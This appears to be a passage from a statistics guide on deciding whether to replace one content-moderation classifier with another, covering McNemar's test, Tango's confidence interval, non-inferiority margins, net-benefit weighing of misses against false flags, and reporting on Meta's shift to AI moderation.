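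Running a separate test for each category of harm or each language makes a false difference more likely. With 20 categories and a 5% limit for each, the chance of at least one is up to 64%. Holm's correction would require a p-value below 0.0025 for the first significant result, which the exact test can't reach with fewer than ten discordant items in the category. An evaluator who applies the correction to small categories will therefore miss real losses. It makes sense to name a few critical categories in advance, correct for those, and treat low p-values elsewhere as a reason to collect more samples.

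#### One answer from several test sets

An evaluator may instead want a single p-value for whether B is worse anywhere. Kübler and colleagues describe three ways to get one. The pooled test adds up b and c separately over all the test sets and runs McNemar's test on the two totals. The largest-drop test calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each set, takes the highest value, and simulates fair coin tosses to find how often chance would produce a value at least that high in any of the sets. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the separate p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. For T test sets, it compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom.

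Take five sets of harmful prompts in different languages, with 40 discordant prompts in each. The one-sided p-values for a loss of sensitivity depend on how the loss is spread:

| Discordant prompts (only A right to only B right) | Pooled | Largest drop | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 to 16 in every language | 0.003 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 30 to 10 in one language, 20 to 20 in the others | 0.09 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

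The pooled test is best at detecting a small loss everywhere, and the largest-drop test is best at detecting a large loss in one place. Fisher's method is a compromise between the two. Kübler and colleagues suggest raising an alarm if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05, which puts the risk of a false alarm at up to 15%. A platform that worries mainly about one language or one kind of harm should choose the largest-drop test before it sees the results.

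The pooled p-value stays the same however the evaluator divides the items into sets, while the other two can change. All three methods assume independent items, so they don't suit five translations of the same prompts. The translations of each prompt should instead form one cluster in Durkalski's test or one of the alternatives.

### Classifiers built for different jobs

McNemar's statistic may be huge only because two classifiers do different things. Addagada compared an earlier version of Semalith with PromptGuard 2, Meta's prompt injection detector. On 4,793 messages from ToxicChat, Semalith classified 4,313 correctly and PromptGuard 2 classified 408 correctly. McNemar's statistic was 3,727, far above the significance threshold of 3.84. Addagada says the two are not equivalent, because PromptGuard 2 aims to catch as much as possible and Semalith distinguishes 22 categories.

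PromptGuard flagged 98% of the benign ToxicChat messages, and most messages were benign, so the McNemar statistic mainly measures its false alarms. PromptGuard was significantly better on several test sets that contain only harmful prompts, where any classifier that flags nearly everything scores well. Counting harmful and benign messages in one table hides this trade-off. A 98% false-positive rate is also a reason to check the threshold and the conversion of scores into flags before running any test.

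Addagada announces results for 16 benchmarks but reports 4 wins for Semalith, 14 for PromptGuard and 2 without a significant difference, which adds up to 20. Another table gives minimum values of McNemar's statistic for Semalith against Llama Guard 3, although the individual verdicts for Llama Guard were not yet available. The differences between the two classifiers are large enough to calculate these minimums without the verdicts. On HackaPrompt, sensitivities of 99.4% and 8.4% imply a statistic of at least about 1,350 regardless of how the classifiers' errors overlap, which supports the published minimum of 1,000.

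Even so, a platform learns little from the result that it couldn't have learned from the two products' descriptions. If it needs protection from both prompt injection and general harm, it could run Semalith and Llama Guard together, and testing which one is more accurate would not help it make that decision. McNemar's test is most useful when both classifiers are meant to enforce the same policy on the same kind of traffic.

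## When should one classifier replace the other?

A platform should replace classifier A with classifier B if B's gains outweigh its extra errors on the platform's real traffic, and if the evaluation rules out any loss larger than the platform can accept. The p-value from McNemar's test isn't enough to decide this, because it doesn't show how large B's lead might be or how much harm each kind of error does.

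### What a p-value leaves open

A non-significant result does not show that two classifiers are equally good. If A and B each catch 5 of 500 harmful prompts that the other misses, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity is about −1.2 to 1.2 percentage points. If each catches 50 that the other misses, the interval is about −3.9 to 3.9 points, so either classifier could be considerably better, although McNemar's p-value is 1 in both cases.

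Researchers sometimes mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of equality. In *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016) compare two skin tests for allergies. Only eight of the patients were allergic to lanolin alcohol, so the 12.5-point difference between the tests' sensitivities amounts to one patient. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −10 to 35 points. Because it included zero, they accept the hypothesis of equal sensitivity, although the data are compatible with a difference of 35 points.

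When a result is not significant, the program by Roldán-Nofuentes uses the observed data to estimate the probability that the test missed a real difference. Card and colleagues warn against estimating it this way. A confidence interval is more useful because it shows which differences remain plausible.

A statistically significant difference may also be too small to matter. Suppose that, out of 100,000 harmful items, A catches 900 that B misses and B catches 1,100 that A misses. The p-value is 0.000008, but B's catch rate is only 0.2 percentage points higher. On a platform with 10,000 harmful items a day, B would catch 20 more, which may not justify the work of switching.

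### Three aims

Before it looks at the results, the platform has to decide whether it wants to show that B is better or only that B is not much worse, which statisticians call non-inferiority. Non-inferiority may be enough if B is cheaper or faster. Doctors use the same reasoning for treatments with practical advantages. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of stroke patients who each had a ward round by video and one in person on the same day. The study aims to show that the video assessments are not much less accurate than the in-person ones.

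The third aim is equivalence, meaning that neither classifier is better than the other by more than a set amount. It suits a platform that wants its overall error rates to stay the same, for example because it staffed its review team for the current number of flags.

Non-inferiority and equivalence both require a margin, the largest difference the platform would accept. The table uses a margin of 2 percentage points for the invented example of 200 harmful and 800 benign prompts. In that example, B's sensitivity is 5 points higher and its specificity is 1 point lower.

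| Aim | Required interval for B minus A | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is better | 95% interval entirely above 0 | No (−0.4 to 10.7) | No (−2.8 to 0.8) |
| B is at most 2 points worse | 90% interval entirely above −2 | Yes (0.5 to 9.7) | No (−2.5 to 0.5) |
| A and B are within 2 points | 90% interval entirely between −2 and 2 | No (0.5 to 9.7) | No (−2.5 to 0.5) |

The last two rows use a 90% interval because it leaves a 5% risk of error at each end, and a claim of non-inferiority can fail at only one end. Equivalence requires passing a one-sided test at each end. *Accuracy of final canine retraction with and without a palatal power arm*, a dental trial, explains that this is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie within the margins. The 90% interval for sensitivity lies above zero, but to claim that B is better, the 95% interval must also lie above zero.

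Two classifiers with equivalent rates can still give different verdicts on individual samples, so a platform that needs the same verdicts also has to set a limit on how often the classifiers disagree.

#### The margin

The choice of margin can determine the outcome. *Noninferiority and Equivalence Evaluation of Clinical Performance* compares several ways of producing mammograms for doctors to read remotely. Every pair of methods had equivalent specificity with a margin of 10 points, but one pair did not with a margin of 5 points. In the invented example, widening the margin for specificity from 2 to 3 points would make B non-inferior, so the platform must choose the margin before seeing the results.

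A margin from another field may be far too wide. *Equivalence of Type 2 Diabetes Prevalence Estimates* uses a margin of 2.5 percentage points to compare two ways of estimating how common diabetes is. On a platform with ten million mostly benign items a day, losing 2.5 points of specificity would add about 250,000 false flags daily.

### Tango's interval

The intervals in the table come from a method that Toshiro Tango published in 1998. It goes through the possible values of B's true lead, written θ, and keeps those that the observed counts don't contradict. For each value it calculates:

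z(θ) = (c − b − nθ) / √(n × [2q + θ(1 − θ)])

The numerator is the gap between B's observed lead and the lead expected if θ were true, both counted in items. The denominator is the typical chance error in that lead. It depends on q, the best estimate of the share of items that only A gets right, assuming that B's true lead is θ:

q = [√(k² + 8nbθ(1 − θ)) − k] / 4n, where k = (2n − c + b)θ − b − c

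The 95% interval contains every θ for which z(θ) is between −1.96 and 1.96, and the 90% interval uses 1.645 instead. A computer finds the two ends by trial and error.

When θ is zero, q is (b + c)/2n and z(θ) becomes (c − b)/√(b + c), the square root of McNemar's statistic. Tango's 95% interval therefore excludes zero exactly when the uncorrected McNemar test is significant at the 5% level. The simplest interval, B's observed lead plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does not always agree with the test. It also fails when the classifiers never disagree. If they give the same verdict on all 200 harmful prompts, the simple interval runs from 0 to 0, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty about the difference, while Tango's runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points.

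Erdoğan and Gülhan review simulations of more than a dozen such intervals. Tango's interval performs well in most of the simulations, though in some it was wider than necessary for small samples. The simple interval does poorly in small samples and acceptably in large ones.

### Requiring both sensitivity and specificity to hold up

A platform usually needs B to be non-inferior on both measures. Jun-mo Nam's non-inferiority test, which Hengelbrock and colleagues call a standard method, uses the same formula as Tango's interval. The evaluator sets θ in that formula to minus the margin and checks whether z is above 1.645.

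In the invented example, with a margin of 2 points, z is 2.50 for sensitivity (one-sided p = 0.006) and 1.09 for specificity (one-sided p = 0.14). B passes on sensitivity but not on specificity, so the evaluator can't claim that B is non-inferior on both.

B would wrongly pass under one published method. In *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity*, Shan, Amei and Young (2015) reason that the two significance levels can be multiplied because the harmful and benign groups are independent. For an overall level of 0.05, they test sensitivity and specificity each at the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22. Both of B's p-values are below 0.22.

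Multiplying the levels controls the risk only if B is exactly at the margin on both measures. Suppose B is much more sensitive than A, but its specificity is worse by exactly the margin. B will almost always pass the sensitivity test and will pass the specificity test 22% of the time, so the actual risk of a false claim is about 22%. Testing each measure at 5% limits the risk to 5%, for the same reason as when B must show a gain on both.

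Shan and colleagues' example shows how weak the evidence can be under their rule. They compare two scans for recurrent throat cancer in 11 patients with cancer and 25 without. Each scan alone found 3 of the 11 cancers. With a margin of 1 point, the large-sample test of sensitivity has a p-value of about 0.48, which is no evidence of non-inferiority. But two of their four methods, including the one they recommend, give a joint p-value below 0.05.

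The warning about small samples is justified. With 50 people in each group and margins of 5 points, the large-sample method led to false claims 8.2% of the time instead of 5%, while the recommended exact method kept the rate just below 5%.

Requiring success on both measures also reduces power. If each test has an 80% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 64%. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* therefore sets the power of the two tests so that their product reaches the overall target. For 80% overall power, each test needs about 89%.

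### From rates to daily consequences

Suppose a platform handles 10 million items a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. That is 10,000 harmful items and 9,990,000 benign ones. A replacement classifier that raises sensitivity by 3 percentage points but lowers specificity by 0.1 points would catch 300 more harmful items a day and add 9,990 false flags.

Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed harmful item is compared with a false flag. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false flag. If a share p of the items is harmful, and B gains g in sensitivity and loses l in specificity, B reduces the total cost when:

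M × p × g > F × (1 − p) × l

Dividing both sides by F × p × g gives the break-even ratio:

M/F > l(1 − p) / (g × p)

In this example, the right-hand side, which is the break-even ratio, is 9,990/300, or 33.3. B is the better choice if the platform would accept more than 33.3 additional false flags to catch one more harmful item. If one item in 100 were harmful, the break-even ratio would be 3.3.

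The harm from a false flag, F, depends on what happens after the flag. If a reviewer dismisses it in half a minute, the harm is small. The user is harmed much more when the content is removed or blocked in particular countries, or when they lose their account, all of which Gomez and colleagues list as possible consequences.

#### Net benefit

Doctors face the same trade-off. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* discusses whether a new test that raises specificity by 10% and lowers sensitivity by 5% should replace the old one. The answer depends on how harmful it is to miss a disease compared with treating someone unnecessarily. As early as 1985, *On statistical comparison of two diagnostic tests* included such harms in its comparison of two ways of detecting thyroid cancer.

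The usual measure today is net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and colleagues introduced in 2006 as part of decision curve analysis. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces it to a formula by Charles Peirce, which adds a profit for every true positive and subtracts a loss for every false positive. Dividing by the profit expresses the result in true positives:

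net benefit = (true positives / N) − w × (false positives / N)

Here w is the harm of a false flag divided by the value of a catch, or F/M. Doctors often derive w from a probability. According to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*, w is P/(1 − P), where P is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. If one miss is as bad as 100 false flags, w is 1/100 and P is 1/101, so the platform should flag any item with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful.

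The evaluator has to use the share of harmful items in real traffic, not in the test sample. *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures* recommends the same adjustment when doctors use a test in a population with a different level of risk. In the invented sample, 20% of prompts are harmful, and B breaks even when a miss is as bad as 0.8 false flags. If only one item in 1,000 were harmful, B would break even when a miss is as bad as about 200 false flags.

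The change in the mix also affects the share of flags that are correct. In the sample, 80% of A's flags are correct. On the platform, A would catch 8,000 harmful items a day and flag 499,500 benign ones, so only 1.6% of its flags would be correct. B would catch 8,500 harmful items and flag 599,400 benign ones. The table gives each classifier's net benefit, measured in harmful items caught per day.

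| False flags as bad as one miss | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1,990 | −3,488 | Flag nothing |
| 100 | 3,005 | 2,506 | A |
| 300 | 6,335 | 6,502 | B |

The first row is a reminder to compare both classifiers with using no classifier. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* describes the medical version of this check, which compares using a test with treating everyone and treating no one.

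These figures are as uncertain as the rates used to calculate them. In the last row, B's advantage is 167 harmful items a day. The harmful and benign groups are independent, so their variances add, and the 95% interval runs from about −630 to 960. So even a platform that knows exactly how to weigh missed harmful items against wrongly flagged benign ones can't choose confidently between A and B from this sample.

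Specificity causes most of the difficulty, because even tiny losses matter when nearly everything is benign. Suppose the platform can accept a loss of 0.1 percentage points of specificity, and the classifiers are equally specific but disagree on 1% of benign items. The platform would need about 62,000 benign items to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority, but it would only have to label the 620 or so on which the classifiers disagree.

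#### Severity

A single value for M gives every miss the same weight, but missing a threat of violence may be worse than missing many insults. Suppose 3 of the 10 harmful prompts that only A catches are threats and 7 are insults, while all 20 that only B catches are insults. If missing a threat is as bad as missing 10 insults, A's catches are equivalent to 37 insults and B's to 20. A's catches outweigh B's whenever a threat counts for more than about 4.3 insults.

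However, three threats are very little evidence. The p-value is 0.35 when the denominator uses the sum of the squared weights, as it does for items with unequal chances of selection. A platform that cares most about threats should collect a separate sample of them and set a stricter margin for that sample. The weights depend on what the platform owes to the people threatened or insulted, so a statistical method can't supply them.

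### When the rates are equal but the verdicts differ

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) uses the term "predictive churn" for the disagreement rate between an old model and its replacement. When accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, this rate can be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

Switching classifiers can affect many people even when the error rates stay the same. For example, the two classifiers with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity disagree on 20% of harmful posts and 3.3% of benign ones. On the platform with 10 million items a day, switching to B would newly flag about 166,500 benign posts a day and stop flagging as many others. It would also miss 1,000 harmful posts that the old classifier caught and catch 1,000 that it missed. The platform should count accounts as well as posts, because a user whose normal way of writing triggers B will be flagged repeatedly and may be suspended.

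The evaluator should then read the discordant items and sort them by category, language and severity. Meta's recent experience shows why, although Meta is mainly replacing human reviewers with language models. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports the company's claim that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. Employees told the *Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Both accounts could be true, because a system can do better on average but worse in some languages.

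In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues urge Meta to publish test results that show how its models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They chair the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the Board also calls for continual evaluation of how automated systems perform for the users most at risk.

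The items can also be sorted by political side. In *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, Wallace (2026) describes a dispute before Brazil's electoral court during the 2026 presidential election. Meta attributed restrictions on the campaigns' accounts to technical errors, but the electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors differed between the candidates. A platform that compares classifiers before an election can check whether the newly flagged posts come mostly from one side.

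If the sorted items show that each classifier is better in different categories, the platform can use each one where it is better. Meta appears to be introducing its models by category. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* describes a test in which language models detected celebrity impersonation better than both the company's existing automation and its human reviewers. That result supports switching to language models for detecting impersonation, but not for detecting hate speech.

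### Keeping both classifiers

A platform can also run both classifiers on every item. If it flags an item when either classifier does, it gains the harmful items that only B catches, but loses the benign ones that only A passes:

sensitivity = A's sensitivity + c_H / (harmful items)

specificity = A's specificity − b_N / (benign items)

If it flags an item only when both classifiers do, the changes go the other way:

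sensitivity = A's sensitivity − b_H / (harmful items)

specificity = A's specificity + c_N / (benign items)

Alternatively, the platform can send disagreements to human reviewers. The table shows the results for its 10 million daily items at the rates from the invented example, if the reviewers are always right.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful items caught per day | False flags per day |
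|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80% | 95% | 8,000 | 499,500 |
| B alone | 85% | 94% | 8,500 | 599,400 |
| Flag if either does | 90% | 91.25% | 9,000 | 874,125 |
| Flag only if both do | 75% | 97.75% | 7,500 | 224,775 |
| People settle disagreements | 90% | 97.75% | 9,000 | 224,775 |

Calculating these figures requires the paired table. An evaluator who had only the separate scores and assumed independent errors would expect a sensitivity of 97% when a flag from either classifier is enough. The actual sensitivity is 90%, because the classifiers tend to miss the same prompts.

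Leaving human review aside, A alone is never the best option here. Flagging only when both classifiers agree has the highest net benefit if a miss is as bad as 30 to 375 false flags. B alone is best from 375 to about 550, and flagging when either classifier does is best above that. The operator originally asked only whether to replace A with B, which left out the combined rules that are best over most of this range. But a combined rule would require the platform to pay for two classifiers, so it should first check whether changing the threshold of one would achieve a similar result for less.

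Human review would be a full day's work for about 680 people, since the two classifiers would disagree on about 651,000 items a day and each would take 30 seconds to review. The reviewers would also make mistakes, so the results would be worse than the table shows. If they were right 90% of the time, sensitivity would be 88.5% and specificity 97.1%. Their accuracy might be even lower, since disagreements include many of the hardest items. Reviewing only the disagreements most likely to involve serious harm would cost less.

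WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reports that Meta also uses a model to screen out some posts that the company is "highly confident" don't break its rules, which leaves reviewers more time for likelier violations. Where the model can overrule an earlier flag, this works like the rule that both classifiers must agree, and has the same weakness, because every harmful post that the model wrongly clears is a new miss.

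Keeping both classifiers can also make an update less disruptive. Adam and Haibe-Kains (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, combine the outputs of the old and new models so that the update gets fewer items wrong that the old model got right. On image, text and tabular data, their method avoided more of these errors than existing methods.

### Reasons to switch, and reasons to stay

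B may be worth adopting even if it is no more accurate. It may cost less, or run fast enough that chatbot users don't notice a delay. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites a *Financial Times* report that Meta's rollout will probably save it billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that cost is the reason. Meta has also told staff to move moderation from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. A platform that controls its classifier can at least prevent unannounced updates. B may also fit the platform's rules better, for example if it accepts a written policy that staff can edit without retraining the model.

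For these purposes, non-inferiority is the right standard, and the savings can go towards reducing harm. If B saves enough to hire 50 more reviewers, the fair comparison is between A alone and B with those extra reviewers.

The main reason to keep A is consistency. Users and moderators have learned what A flags, and staff who handle appeals know its typical mistakes. When a platform changes classifiers, it punishes some people for posts like those it accepted the week before, which is hard to explain if its policy hasn't changed.

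Appeals limit the harm from false flags only if they work. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who lose their accounts by mistake can often appeal only to another AI system. But when Meta announced the change, it said people would continue to play a key role in critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts (Meta, 2026). If wrongly flagged users can't reach anyone who can help, each false flag does more harm, and B needs a larger gain in sensitivity to justify any loss of specificity.

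Even a brief mistake can do serious harm. Wallace describes how Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta blamed its network security systems, so the case isn't evidence about its content classifiers. But in an average error rate, this suspension would count the same as one of a dormant account.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only if it consistently performs better than current methods in every test. This sounds stricter than non-inferiority, but the document gives no margins, sample sizes or intervals, so an outsider can't tell whether "better" means a large gain on serious harm or a small one on average.

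### A procedure for the decision

The steps below combine statistical results, which the platform can rely on, with choices that it has to make and defend.

1. Choose the aim, the margins and the relative cost of a miss and a false flag, with separate margins for the most serious harms. All of these are judgements. Expressing each margin as a number of items per day makes it easier to discuss with people who aren't statisticians.
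2. Choose the candidate and fix both thresholds on one set of samples, then use a fresh set for the comparison. The evidence for this is strong, since Sunaryono's simulations and experiments show how often reusing data leads to false gains.
3. Run both classifiers on the fresh samples, drawn from all traffic, and save every verdict. A formula gives the number of samples, but it needs a guess at the disagreement rate, preferably from a small pilot.
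4. Have people label all the disagreements without knowing which classifier flagged them, and a random sample of the agreements. It is a mathematical fact that the disagreements are enough for McNemar's test. How many agreements to label is a judgement, and so are the labels of borderline items.
5. Test harmful and benign items separately. Report Tango's interval for each difference, the disagreement rate, and the expected number of extra catches and false flags per day. The calculations rest on well-tested methods, but the daily figures also depend on an estimate of how common harm is.
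6. Read the discordant items by category, language and severity. The counts are evidence, but small groups can differ by chance, and deciding which losses are unacceptable is a judgement.
7. If B still looks better, run it silently beside A on live traffic. A continues to make the decisions while the platform records B's verdicts. How long to wait is a judgement, but a week at least covers the difference between weekdays and weekends.

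The silent trial also gives a precise estimate of the change in specificity with almost no labels. When only one item in 1,000 is harmful, nearly every item that only one classifier flags is benign, so the difference in flag rates is almost the same as the loss of specificity. For example, if B is 5 points more sensitive and 1 point less specific than A, its flag rate will be 1.004 points higher. If the classifiers disagree on 1% of 10 million items in a day, that day's traffic is enough to estimate the difference in flag rates to within about 0.006 points, although many copies of the same spam would make the estimate less precise.

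A silent trial can't show how people will respond to B. Spammers have no reason to adapt to a classifier that doesn't block them, and users can't appeal decisions that have no effect. The platform can learn about adaptation and appeals by first using B on a small, randomly chosen share of accounts, while keeping A available in case it needs to switch back.
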